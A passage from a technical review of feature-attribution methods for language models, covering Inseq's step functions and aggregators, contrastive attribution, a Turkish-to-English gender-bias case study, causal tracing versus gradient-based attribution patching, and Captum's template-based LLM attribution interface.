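Here F is the attributed function and xᵏ is the k-th point. Along the path, each dimension of the embedding must move from its baseline value to its real value without reversing direction. Sanyal and Ren impose this condition so that the sum is a valid approximation of the integral. The scores then add up to F(input) − F(baseline), as in ordinary Integrated Gradients.

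The algorithm builds the path backwards from the real word. It searches the nearest words in the vocabulary, picks one as an anchor, and adjusts any dimension of the anchor that would break the condition. Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions, with the real word at (1.0, 0.8), the baseline at (0, 0) and four steps in total. A nearby word lies at (0.6, 0.9). Its first value can stay because 0.6 is between 0 and 1.0. Its second value, 0.9, is outside the range from 0 to 0.8, so the algorithm replaces it with the value one step back from the real word, 0.8 − 0.8/4 = 0.6. The new point is (0.6, 0.6), and the algorithm then searches for the next anchor.

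Sanyal and Ren tried two rules for picking the anchor. The greedy rule adjusts every nearby word and chooses the one that moved least. The other rule chooses the word with the most dimensions already in range. The greedy rule did better on average.

Tests of the method covered three models (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) and three datasets of film reviews. For DistilBERT on one dataset, the average distance from the path to the nearest real word fell from 0.344 to 0.229 with the greedy rule. Comprehensiveness, measured by removing the top 20% of words, rose from 0.248 to 0.310.

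Sanyal and Ren report that their method beat the other gradient-based methods on every measure in eight of the nine combinations, but their tables show that GradientSHAP had better sufficiency for BERT on two of the three datasets, with 0.333 against 0.374 on one of them (lower is better). All nine tests used sentiment classifiers, so they do not establish that the bent path helps with generated text. Including the method in Inseq let researchers test this, in keeping with the principle of giving priority to new methods.

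### Step functions

A step function takes the model's output at one generation step and returns a single number. Inseq's *Interpretability for Sequence Generation Models*, the project page for version 0.4.0, lists seven step functions. In the table, y is the generated token and p(y) is its probability.

| Step function | Value |
|---|---|
| Logit | The raw score of y before the softmax |
| Probability | p(y) |
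| Entropy | −Σ p(v) · log p(v) over all tokens v in the vocabulary |
| Cross-entropy | −log p(y) |
| Perplexity | 2 to the power of the cross-entropy |
| Contrastive probability difference | p(y) − p(y′), where y′ is a named alternative |
| Monte Carlo dropout probability | p(y), adjusted using several noisy runs of the model |

Inseq can use a step function to compute an extra score for each generated token, which it prints in a row under the attribution heatmap. *Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that continues "To innovate one should" with "think outside the box". The word "innovate" had the most influence on "think", which had a probability of only 0.5. As the idiom went on, its earlier words became more important and the model became more certain. The heatmap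 alone would not have shown the model's initial uncertainty.

The same function can also be the attributed function. For example, attributing the entropy shows which words made the model's next-token prediction more or less certain, regardless of which token it generated.

Contrastive attribution works this way too. The 2024 paper uses the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" with the continuation "barking" and the alternative "crying", both of which are grammatical. Suppose "from" adds 0.05 to the probability of each verb, while "dog" adds 0.20 to "barking" and 0.01 to "crying". If the attributed function is the probability of "barking", both words get credit. If it is the difference between the two probabilities, "from" scores 0.05 − 0.05 = 0 and "dog" scores 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19. The grammatical contribution cancels out, leaving the part that favoured "barking" over "crying".

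In version 0.4.0, the two texts had to match token for token. This ruled out many natural comparisons, because the tokenizer may split "helpless" into two pieces and "helpful" into three. Version 0.5.0 relaxed the requirement.

The Monte Carlo function deals with uncertainty by using dropout, a training technique that switches off random units of a network. Leaving dropout on after training makes the model give slightly different probabilities on each run. In Inseq's later source code, the function makes five such runs by default. It returns the number of standard deviations between the ordinary probability and the average of those runs, even though its name ends in "avg". The result is only meaningful if the model contains dropout layers or some other source of noise.

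The perplexity function in the same code also does not quite match its description. Perplexity should be 100 when a model chooses evenly among 100 words. But PyTorch computes cross-entropy with natural logarithms, and Inseq then raises 2 to the power of the result, which gives about 24. The ranking of tokens stays the same, but the values cannot be safely compared with perplexities from other software.

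Users can add their own functions. Each one receives the model, its output and the target tokens, and must return one number per text. Once registered under a name, a function can supply either the value to be attributed or an extra score. Gradient-based methods must differentiate the function being attributed, so with them a count, such as the number of likely next tokens, can only serve as an extra score.

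### Aggregators

Most methods produce scores that are too fine-grained to read. Sarti and colleagues use the example of the word "Explanation", which a tokenizer may split into "Expl" and "anation". Each piece has one score per embedding dimension. An aggregator merges scores across pieces or across dimensions, and `AggregatorPipeline` lets the user chain several aggregators. In the example, the first aggregator merges the two pieces into a word that still has one score per dimension, and the second merges those scores into one.

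The order of merging tokens and taking vector lengths can change the result. Inseq's later code merges neighbouring tokens by keeping the value furthest from zero, along with its sign, so 0.3, −0.7 and 0.1 become −0.7. Suppose "Expl" has the scores (3, 0) and "anation" has (0, 4). Merging them first gives (3, 4), a vector of length 5. Taking the lengths first gives 3 and 4, which merge to 4. Neither order is wrong, but two studies that use different orders can report different scores for the same word from the same gradients.

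The user can also merge scores over longer stretches of text. In summarisation, for example, they can combine word scores into one score for each sentence of the source document, which is easier to read than a matrix with hundreds of rows. Merging generated tokens also requires merging any step scores, and the right rule depends on the score. The probability of a two-token word is the product of the two tokens' probabilities, while its cross-entropy is the sum of theirs. Users who register a new step function can therefore specify how to merge its values.

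Another aggregator, `PairAggregator`, compares two attribution matrices by subtracting one from the other. Sarti and colleagues used it to compare translations that differ in the gender of a pronoun.

### Datasets, selected words and large models

Inseq can attribute many texts in one call by processing them in batches. The outputs usually differ in length, so the loop temporarily removes each text once it reaches its end to avoid wasting computation on it.

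Researchers often need only part of the matrix. Someone studying how a translation model chooses pronouns can give the pronoun's start and end positions, and Inseq then computes only the columns for that span. If the pronoun is one token in a 12-token translation, Inseq skips 11 of the 12 attribution steps.

The command-line tool offers the same functions without a Python script. `inseq attribute` works on texts that the user types in, and `inseq attribute-dataset` works on a dataset from Hugging Face. Both commands accept the same settings as the Python function. An example on the Inseq project page translates 20 English sentences into Italian, attributes them with saliency in batches of eight, and saves the heatmaps to a web page.

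Large models also need a lot of memory. Inseq can work with models in 8-bit form, which stores each weight in a quarter of the space of the usual 32-bit format. Gradient-based methods need a backward pass through the model, and a new release of bitsandbytes, the compression library, made this possible for 8-bit models. Inseq could then use input times gradient to attribute text from the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 in less than 6 GB of graphics memory. In 32-bit form, the weights alone would take up about that much.

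Compression slightly changes the model's calculations, so it could also change the scores. Sarti and colleagues found minimal differences from the full-precision results, but they describe their check as a "minimal manual evaluation" and give no figures. Anyone using 8-bit attributions for a different model would benefit from repeating the comparison on a few examples.

### Limits stated by the developers

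Inseq makes it easy to run several methods on the same text and see whether they agree. Agreement alone is weak evidence that the methods are right, since two methods that use the same gradients can share the same error. Sarti and colleagues acknowledge that Inseq does not provide a way to measure whether a method is faithful or plausible. The developers planned to connect Inseq with ferret for this purpose, but in version 0.4.0 this was still listed as future work.

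Sarti and colleagues also warn against using Inseq's explanations in high-risk settings or showing them to the users of a product. Researchers still disagree about how reliable the underlying methods are, and people tend to read their own expectations into a heatmap. The team asks Inseq's users to check the results case by case.

The list of methods was also incomplete, which the developers explained by the pace of research and their small team. They planned to add layer-wise relevance propagation, several methods that refine raw attention weights, and activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state to see how the output changes. They also hoped to trace outputs to examples in the training data. Value zeroing, one of the planned methods, was added in 2024.

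## Two demonstrations of contrastive attribution in 2023

Sarti and colleagues included two case studies in their 2023 paper on Inseq. One looked for gender bias in a translation model, and the other looked for the layers of GPT-2 involved in factual recall. Both compare an output with a specified alternative. Yin and Neubig introduced this approach for language models in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022).

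### Why this word instead of that one

Yin and Neubig thought ordinary heatmaps were uninformative for language models. Predicting a word involves part of speech, number, tense and meaning at once, so an ordinary score mixes the evidence for all of them. The example "Can you stop the dog from", completed by "barking", comes from their paper. Input times gradient usually scores "from" highest there, though "from" fits "crying" and "walking" just as well.

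Their solution was to attribute the difference between two candidate tokens. Let D = q(y) − q(y′), where q is the model's output (the logit, for example), y is the token it chose and y′ is the alternative. They adapted three methods:

| Method | Contrastive score of input token i |
|---|---|
| Gradient norm | sum of the absolute values of ∂D/∂xᵢ |
| Input times gradient | xᵢ · ∂D/∂xᵢ |
| Erasure | D with the full input − D with token i set to zero |

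The input words that stand out in a contrastive attribution depend on the alternative output. Yin and Neubig found that "dog" stood out when they compared "barking" with "crying", but "stop" stood out when they compared "barking" with "walking", perhaps because people want barking to stop more often than walking.

The scores also depend on whether q is a logit or a probability. The difference between two log probabilities equals the difference between the two logits, so the logits of other words in the vocabulary don't affect it. Inseq's built-in step function subtracts probabilities, so the other words still have some effect. Suppose "barking" has a probability of 0.6, "biting" 0.3 and "crying" 0.1. Raising the logit of "biting" shrinks the other two probabilities in proportion, which narrows the gap of 0.5 between them. An input word that raises only the logit of "biting" would therefore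 get a negative score in a comparison of "barking" with "crying".

Yin and Neubig tested the method on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the ungrammatical "Many teenagers were helping herself". In each pair, an earlier word, here "teenagers", determines which version is grammatical. Across 12 types of sentence pair, contrastive scores for GPT-2 and GPT-Neo generally matched these words better than ordinary scores did. The ordinary scores did not always do better than random numbers. The improvement tended to be larger when the determining word was further from the prediction. These results support the plausibility of contrastive scores but do not establish their faithfulness.

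They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The students were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with input times gradient and 65.6% with its contrastive version. For erasure, the contrastive version raised accuracy from 63.1% to 64.6%. Both gains are small, though Yin and Neubig report them as statistically significant. When GPT-2 itself had chosen the wrong word, the students were right only 52.3% of the time even with contrastive explanations, close to the 50% expected by chance.

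A grammar test supplies the alternative token, but when a model answers an open question wrongly, someone usually has to choose one. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which studies failures of newer models, picks from the model's ten most likely tokens the highest-ranked one that would plausibly have led to a better answer. If none would, the researchers look at the top ten of a stronger model from the same family, such as Qwen3-8B for Qwen3-4B. If that also fails, they pick a token by hand. The explanation therefore depends partly on a person's judgement of what the model should have written.

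### "He" or "she" in 49 translations

The Turkish pronoun "o" can mean "he", "she" or "it", so a translator into English often has to pick a gender that the source does not give. Sarti and colleagues put 49 occupations into the template "O bir …" ("He/She is a …") and ran the sentences through a MarianMT translation model. The model used "she" in only five of the 49 translations and never produced a gender-neutral version.

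They then used saliency, Integrated Gradients and input times gradient to score how much the Turkish pronoun and the occupation contributed to the English pronoun. For each method they ranked the 49 occupations by score and compared the ranking with US labour statistics, using Kendall's τ (−1 means the rankings are exactly reversed).

They made this comparison in two ways. First, they took the model's own translation and tested whether the scores rose with an occupation's imbalance, its distance from an even split of men and women. Second, they used forced decoding to score both "He is a …" and "She is a …", subtracted the "she" scores from the "he" scores, and compared the result with the percentage of women in the occupation. An asterisk marks a correlation significant at the 5% level.

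| | Own translation: pronoun | Own translation: occupation | "He" minus "she": pronoun | "He" minus "she": occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | −0.16 | 0.25* | 0.23* | 0.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.08 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Input times gradient | −0.11 | 0.22* | 0.22* | −0.01 |

For the probability of the English pronoun, τ was 0.01 in the first comparison and −0.44 in the second, which was also significant. A τ of −0.44 means that in about 72% of pairs of occupations, the model had a weaker preference for "he" in the occupation with more women. The first comparison could not show this pattern because it ignores whether women or men are the majority. It treats an occupation with 90% women and one with 90% men as equally unbalanced, but the model may strongly prefer "he" only for the one with 90% men.

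Sarti and colleagues take the −0.44 as support for contrastive approaches. However, a researcher could calculate this figure from two model probabilities per sentence, without any attribution scores, so it only supports comparing outputs. Sarti and colleagues present the study as a demonstration of what Inseq can do, not as a definitive analysis of bias. The study treats gender as binary and uses the American workforce as the standard for translations from Turkish.

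### Why the three methods disagree

On the model's own translations, the occupation's score correlates significantly with gender imbalance under saliency and input times gradient, but not under Integrated Gradients. Sarti and colleagues note the weaker correlation but do not explain it.

Part of the gap may be due to chance. With 49 occupations, a τ has to be above roughly 0.19 to be significant, so 0.22 is significant and 0.17 is not, even though the two values are close. The gap between 0.25 and 0.09 is larger, but the paper does not test whether that gap is significant.

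Saliency and input times gradient both use the gradient at the actual sentence, so their results are not independent. The overlap is especially close for the pronoun, because "O" has the same embedding in all 49 sentences and multiplying by the input rescales its gradient in the same way every time. Integrated Gradients can also detect an effect that the occupation had early on the path from the baseline, which the other two methods would miss.

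Sarti and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients with enough steps to keep the sum of its raw scores within 0.05 of the correct total. They then scored each word by the Euclidean length of its vector of raw scores, as they did for the other two methods. This removed the signs, and with them much of what sets Integrated Gradients apart. For example, a word with raw scores of 0.3 and −0.3 contributes nothing overall, but its vector has a length of 0.42.

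The order of the steps creates a further problem for the second comparison. Yin and Neubig subtract the two outputs, then compute one gradient. The Turkish study computed separate gradients for "he" and "she" and subtracted their lengths. Suppose the two pronouns shared all the probability, so that any gain for one was a loss for the other. If the occupation's gradient for "he" were (0.3, −0.4), its gradient for "she" would be (−0.3, 0.4). Both have length 0.5, so the difference between the lengths is zero, however much the occupation matters. Subtracting the outputs first gives a gradient of (0.6, −0.8), which has length 1.

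This may help to explain the zeros in the last column. The 49 sentences differ only in the occupation, so every difference in the pronoun's probability must come from that word. Yet with saliency and input times gradient, the correlation appears on the Turkish pronoun "o". The scores may still be calculated correctly, because the effect of a small change to "o" can depend on the occupation beside it. But a reader of the table who didn't know how the sentences were built would look for the stereotype in the wrong word.

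The Dutch translation of "The teacher loses her job" gives firmer evidence because Sarti and colleagues changed the text itself. When they replaced the masculine "leraar" with the gender-neutral "leerkracht", the probability of "haar" ("her") rose by 0.20 and the noun's score for the pronoun rose by 0.18. The change in probability shows directly that the Dutch noun influences the pronoun, as the heatmap had suggested.

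### Looking for facts inside GPT-2

The second case study was an attempt to reproduce a result from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which investigated where a model recalls a fact. Each layer of GPT-2 has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, usually called an MLP, which processes each token separately. The numbers that a part or a whole layer outputs are called its activations.

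Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer.

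The importance of that activation is its indirect effect:

indirect effect = p("Seattle") in the restored run − p("Seattle") in the corrupted run

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single layer's output at the last token of the subject recovered up to 8.7 points, at layer 15. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoring activations in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there.

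The third run has to be repeated for every activation. For the MLPs alone, a ten-token prompt needs 48 × 10 = 480 runs per fact. Sarti and colleagues proposed a cheaper alternative, Contrastive Attribution Tracing (CAT). For each fact they take a true and a false answer, such as "Madrid" and "Paris" for "The capital of Second Spanish Republic is". The attributed function is the difference between the two probabilities, and the score of an activation a is

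a · ∂[p(true answer) − p(false answer)]/∂a

A backward pass computes the gradients for all layers on its way to the input, so one forward and one backward pass are enough for the whole grid of layers and tokens. The example code in the paper instead loops over the 48 layers and repeats the attribution for each one.

The CAT scores, averaged over 1,000 facts, were high in the same two places that Meng and colleagues had found: the middle layers at the end of the subject and the last layers at the end of the prompt. Sarti and colleagues say the results "closely match" and show the two heatmaps together, but do not quantify the agreement. The match is still interesting because Meng and colleagues had found causal tracing more informative than gradient-based scores such as Integrated Gradients.

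### What CAT lacks beside an intervention

Causal tracing changes an activation and observes the effect on the output, whereas CAT estimates that effect from a gradient. Sarti and colleagues acknowledge that CAT therefore lacks the causal guarantees of patching methods such as causal tracing, which swap activations between runs.

CAT also has no corrupted run, so it compares each activation with zero. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, had already described a gradient method that keeps the second prompt:

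(clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient in the corrupted run

Suppose an activation is 5.0 for the Space Needle and 4.9 for another landmark, and the gradient is 0.1 in both runs. CAT gives the activation a score of 0.5, while attribution patching gives it 0.01. Most of the CAT score comes from something the two landmarks share, which cannot explain why the answer is Seattle. CAT's contrast between two answers removes this shared activity only where it favours both answers equally.

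Sarti and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, CAT was the most efficient technique of its kind. Attribution patching needs just one more forward pass. Nanda estimated that, for a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, it would be about 30,000 times faster than patching every attention head at every position. He found that it worked fairly well for small activations, such as the output of one head, but badly for large ones, such as a layer's entire state. He recommended using it for exploration and checking the most promising results with real patching.

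The result that CAT reproduced may depend on how the input is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the MLP experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of facts, but instead of adding noise they swapped the subject for a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. The clear peak around layer 16 almost disappeared, and across settings the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that don't occur in normal use, though they do not claim the peak is an illusion. CAT adds no noise, so its agreement with Meng and colleagues could be evidence for the peak, but it is hard to say how strong without a measure of how closely the profiles match.

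### How far gradients can replace patching

Later tests of attribution patching are the best guide to CAT's reliability, since both methods rely on a linear estimate. One encouraging early result came from Syed, Rager and Conmy, who found in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that attribution patching identified the parts of a model responsible for a task better than existing automated methods, which used real patching.

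Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, also found attribution patching better than the other fast methods they tried, but identified two ways in which it misses important components. First, when an attention weight is close to 0 or 1, the softmax is almost flat, so the gradient is near zero even if the patch would change the weight a great deal. Second, positive and negative effects can cancel. If a component raises the output by 10 through one route and lowers it by 9 through another, its true effect is 1. If the gradient overestimates the second effect by 11%, at 9.99, the estimate falls to 0.01. Their improved version recalculates the attention weights to address the first problem and blocks the gradient through one layer at a time to address the second. They still advise patching the top-ranked components to confirm them.

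Factual recall is a difficult case. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared attribution patching with real patching in models of up to 9 billion parameters. They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The other task in the table is to complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with the right name.

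| Model and task | Attribution patching | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 64.4% |

The correction adds a term for how the slope itself changes. If δ is the change in the activation and H the matrix of second derivatives, the estimate becomes

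gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

For f(x) = x², moving from 1 to 3 changes the output by 8. The slope at 1 is 2, so the linear estimate is 4, and the second term adds the missing 4. The corrected figures in the table come from splitting the move into five steps and applying the formula to each. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the patch. Using only the curvature at the patched neuron made the estimates far worse, with errors above 750%.

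The correction nearly eliminates the error for names but does little for facts. Zhang and Wang did not test CAT, and they patched individual heads and neurons, while CAT scored whole MLPs, so their percentages do not apply directly to CAT. Attribution patching ranked components better than it measured their effects. Its ranking for facts in Gemma-2-2B had a Kendall's τ of 0.72 with the true ranking. CAT's heatmap may likewise be a reasonable guide to which layers to examine first, even if the sizes of its scores are unreliable.

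Sarti and colleagues also suggested that attribution could guide model editing, which changes a model's weights to replace a stored fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work better at the layers where causal tracing locates a fact. They ran real causal tracing on 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each fact at several layers with ROME, a method from Meng and colleagues. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, edits worked slightly less well for facts with a stronger tracing effect there. Even a perfect approximation of causal tracing would therefore have been almost no help in choosing which layer to edit.

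## Captum in late 2023: perturbing features the user defines

In December 2023, Meta's researchers added a language-model interface to Captum, which Miglani and colleagues presented that month at a workshop on open-source language software in Singapore. The interface mostly works by changing the wording of the prompt and running the model again, whereas CAT uses a gradient to estimate what a change inside the model would do. The user decides which pieces of the prompt to score and what text should replace them.

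Captum already had the attribution methods, but they took an array of numbers as input and altered those numbers directly. A prompt reaches the model as a list of token numbers, and changing one at random produces an unrelated token. Version 0.7 added a layer that translates between readable text and the arrays Captum works on and also handles outputs of more than one token.

### Marking features in a template

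The main example is the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". The user writes it as a template with five gaps and supplies the real text for each gap, a replacement (the baseline) and, if needed, a group number. Captum's *Llama2 LLM Attribution*, the official walk-through, groups the features like this:

| Feature | Real text | Replacement | Group |
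|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Dave | Sarah | 0 |
| Pronoun | His | Her | 0 |
| City | Palm Coast | Seattle | 1 |
| State | FL | WA | 1 |
| Occupation | lawyer | doctor | 2 |

Captum replaces all features that share a group number at once and gives them a single score. Without the groups, it would also test mismatched prompts, such as ones that place Palm Coast in Washington or pair the name Dave with "her".

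The user then wraps an attribution method in the new class and names a target text:

```
explainer = LLMAttribution(ShapleyValues(model), tokenizer)
result = explainer.attribute(prompt, target="playing golf, hiking, and cooking.")
```

As Captum's *Utilities* describes, the attribution method itself sees only a list of ones and zeros, where 1 means the real text and 0 the replacement. The rest happens in this order:

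1. The method chooses a list. With three groups, (1, 0, 1) keeps Dave and his job but moves him to Seattle.
2. Captum fills in the template accordingly and tokenizes the result.
3. It runs the model on this prompt followed by the target text, and records the natural logarithm of the probability of each target token.
4. It adds these up to get the log probability of the whole target.
5. The method compares the results for different lists and computes a score for each group.

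Each run gives a number for every target token and for the whole target, so the same altered prompts can be used to explain both. The target's earlier words stay fixed and receive no score, so Captum fills in only the upper block of the attribution matrix.

Grouping also makes exact Shapley values practical to compute. Llama 2's tokenizer splits this prompt into 18 tokens, which have 262,144 combinations of present and absent. Five features have 32 combinations, and three groups have eight.

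If the user gives no target, Captum has the model generate up to 25 tokens, choosing the most probable token at each step, and explains those. If the user gives no replacements, Captum deletes each feature instead, so removing the name leaves a sentence that starts with "lives in Palm Coast". A user can also supply several replacements for a feature, such as five occupations, and have Captum draw from them and average the scores over several trials. The scores then depend less on any single replacement, such as "doctor" or "Seattle".

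### Why phrases instead of tokens

Miglani and colleagues argue that perturbation has a natural justification because each score is based on how the model responded to a real alternative input. This justification only helps if the model can handle the alternative text normally, so they recommend perturbing meaningful units and using realistic replacements. Replacing single tokens often produces text that the model can't handle normally. For example, Llama 2's tokenizer splits "Palm" into "Pal" and "m", so a token-by-token analysis would score the two pieces separately.

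The paper does not include an experiment that compares the two approaches for faithfulness. The closest evidence is in Captum's walk-through, where removing single tokens from the prompt gave mostly positive scores for the target "playing guitar, hiking, and spending time with his family." The walk-through's explanation is that the model was confident in this target, so most changes to the prompt would divert it. But a placeholder in the middle of a sentence may also make any sensible continuation less likely, in which case the positive scores partly measure damage to the prompt. When the walk-through used Seattle and the other realistic replacements, some scores were positive and others negative. Palm Coast, for example, scored positively for golf and negatively for hiking. This fits the argument for realistic replacements, but the target had also changed, so the difference can't be attributed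 to the replacements alone.

With a template, the user can only score the features they chose to vary. In the Palm Coast template, "lives", "personal" and "interests" are fixed text, so they get no score, however much they affect the model's output. Templates suit a user who already suspects that the name or the city matters, but scoring every token is a better start for someone who has no idea why the model wrote something.

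Miglani and colleagues contrast their work with Inseq and Ecco, which they say "primarily focus on gradient-based attribution methods". This was true of Ecco's original version. It was also true of Inseq by number of methods, since six of the nine in version 0.4.0 were gradient-based, but that version also included occlusion and LIME.

The important difference between Captum and Inseq is what they perturb. Inseq's occlusion replaced one token at a time and only afterwards merged the scores into phrases, which isn't equivalent to replacing the whole phrase. Suppose the model reacts to "Palm Coast" only when the name is complete, and the name adds 1.0 to the log probability of "golf". Removing either word loses the full 1.0, so the two scores add up to 2.0, but replacing the whole name gives 1.0. Inseq already had perturbation, so Captum's new contribution was user control over the features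 and their replacements.

### Reading the Palm Coast scores

Miglani and colleagues used sampled Shapley values to explain the target "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." They don't name the model. The first five rows below are their scores, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Feature | Golfing | Hiking | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.4660 | −0.2640 | −0.4515 |
| Palm Coast | 1.0810 | −0.8762 | −0.2699 |
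| FL | 0.6070 | −0.3620 | −0.3513 |
| lawyer | 0.7584 | −0.1966 | 0.0331 |
| His | 0.2217 | −0.0650 | −0.2577 |
| Total | 3.13 | −1.76 | −1.30 |
| Probability multiplied by | 23 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

The paper describes these numbers as effects on the probability of each interest. That can't be literally true. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so no change in it can be larger than 1, and neither can an average of such changes, yet Palm Coast scores 1.081 for golf. Elsewhere the paper says that the attributed function is the log probability of the target, and the numbers make sense on that reading. A difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio:

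log p(golf | Palm Coast) − log p(golf | replacement) = log [p(golf | Palm Coast) / p(golf | replacement)]

Raising e to the power of a score turns it back into a ratio. Palm Coast's score for golf gives e^1.081, or about 2.9, so naming this city instead of the alternatives roughly tripled the probability of golf. Its score for hiking gives e^−0.8762, or about 0.42, so the city cut that probability by more than half. Shapley scores add up to the total change, so the five features together made golf about 23 times as likely as the replacement prompts did.

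The same ratio can describe a small or a large change in probability. Tripling could take golf from 0.1% to 0.3%, or from 30% to nearly 90%. In another example, Miglani and colleagues force the model to score an unlikely target about "open sourcing explainable techniques". Palm Coast gets −2.341 for the word "sourcing", the largest score in magnitude that they report for the city, which means the word's probability falls to about a tenth of what it was. If that probability started at 1%, the fall is less than one percentage point. Anyone using these scores should also look at the probabilities.

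The score of each target word also depends on the words before it. The model scores "hiking" after "playing golf," so the negative score may only mean that, for someone in coastal Florida who plays golf, the model gives some other hobby a higher probability. It doesn't mean that the model associates Palm Coast with a dislike of hiking.

Miglani and colleagues point out a possible gender bias, since "Dave" and "His" both have positive scores for golf and negative ones for cooking. Together, the two features roughly double the probability of golf and halve that of cooking. This is worth investigating, but the code printed for the example draws replacements from both "Sarah … Her" and "John … His". The scores therefore partly compare Dave with another man, which mixes the effect of gender with the effect of this particular name. A proper test of gender bias would swap many male names for many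 female ones and leave everything else unchanged.

The example also goes against the paper's own advice. It scores the city and the state separately, which requires Captum to run prompts that pair Palm Coast with Washington or Massachusetts. The printed code also draws replacement cities and states independently, so it can pair Seattle with Massachusetts. (It also has Palm Beach where the table has Palm Coast.) The walk-through later fixed this by grouping the features. Until someone repeats the analysis with grouped features, it's hard to know how much of the 1.081 is about the city and how much comes from the mismatches.

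### Four examples that made the model less sure

In the second application, the features are whole examples. Developers often put a few solved examples in a prompt to show a model what to do, which is called few-shot prompting. Miglani and colleagues gave a model four solved examples, then asked whether the review "I really liked the movie, it had a captivating plot!" was positive or negative. They computed a Shapley value for each example's effect on the answer "Positive", using a prompt with no examples as the baseline.

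| Example | Its label | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Mild criticism of the actors | Negative | −0.0413 |
| Enthusiastic praise for the story | Positive | −0.2751 |
| Dismissal of the film as wasted time | Negative | −0.2085 |
| Refusal to recommend the film | Negative | −0.0399 |

All four examples lowered the model's confidence in the right answer, which Miglani and colleagues call surprising. The only positive example lowered it the most, so the three negative labels can't fully explain the drop by pushing the model towards "Negative".

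If these are also log probabilities, the total of −0.56 means that the examples reduced the probability of the answer to 57% of its value without them. The model could still give the same answer. For instance, if the answer had a probability of 98% without the examples, it would still have a probability of 56% with them.

Some of the effect may come from how the prompt was built. The code adds a line introducing "some examples of movie reviews" only when at least one example is present. Captum can't score this line separately, so it divides the line's effect equally among the four examples. If the line alone lowered the log probability by 0.16, it would add −0.04 to each example's score, which is about the whole score of two of them. The code also supplies no target, so Captum scores the examples against whatever the model wrote, possibly including the marker that ends the reply. Part of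 the fall in log probability could then relate to the reply's format.

Captum's walk-through repeats the analysis with a Llama 2 chat model and also finds that all four examples made the correct label less likely. But it uses practically the same prompt, so it adds little evidence. The result shows that solved examples can lower a model's confidence, and that a developer can find out which ones do. An example that slightly lowers the model's confidence on an easy positive review may well help on a sarcastic one, so finding out whether these examples are bad in general would require testing them on many reviews, including negative ones, and in different orders.

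### The gradient interface

Version 0.7 also included a class for gradient-based methods, `LLMGradientAttribution`. At first it supported only Integrated Gradients applied to a layer, normally the embedding layer. Captum sums the results into one signed score per token.

Captum's source code shows that the gradient calculation also produces scores for the target words already written, but Captum removes these scores before returning the result. The gradient interface therefore leaves the lower block of the matrix empty as well.

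This interface accepts only tokens as features and does not support templates, realistic replacements or groups. In the walk-through, "lives" had the highest importance score of any word in the Palm Coast prompt. The template analysis could not have shown this, because "lives" is part of the fixed text. The walk-through does not include a test of whether "lives" really matters. A user could test this by rewording the prompt, for instance to "Dave is from Palm Coast", and seeing how the probabilities change.

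### Captum in 2026

Captum, the library Kokhlikyan and colleagues introduced, has had two releases since late 2023, version 0.8.0 in March 2025 and 0.9.0 in April 2026. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*, version 0.8.0 added two gradient-based methods for language models, GradientSHAP and a layer version of input times gradient. It also made the perturbation methods faster by storing the model's intermediate results for the prompt, so the model doesn't have to reprocess it for every target token. Version 0.9.0 needs Python 3.10 and PyTorch 2.3 or later, according to PyPI's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, and no longer supports Captum Insights, the library's separate visualisation tool.

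Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* lists five perturbation methods for language models: feature ablation, exact Shapley values, sampled Shapley values, LIME and Kernel SHAP. The last two score only the target as a whole, so they can't show which word of the target a feature influenced. Users can now process the target in a single pass instead of token by token, which is faster but may give slightly different logits.

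The attributed function can be the log probability or the probability. Miglani and colleagues wrote that users could also supply their own function, such as the entropy, but the Captum source code accepts only those two and has a note to add custom functions later. Captum also has no built-in contrastive option, but for ablation and Shapley values, a user can get the same result by scoring two targets with the same fixed replacements and subtracting one set of scores from the other. With log probabilities, this attributes the difference between the two targets, as Yin and Neubig proposed.

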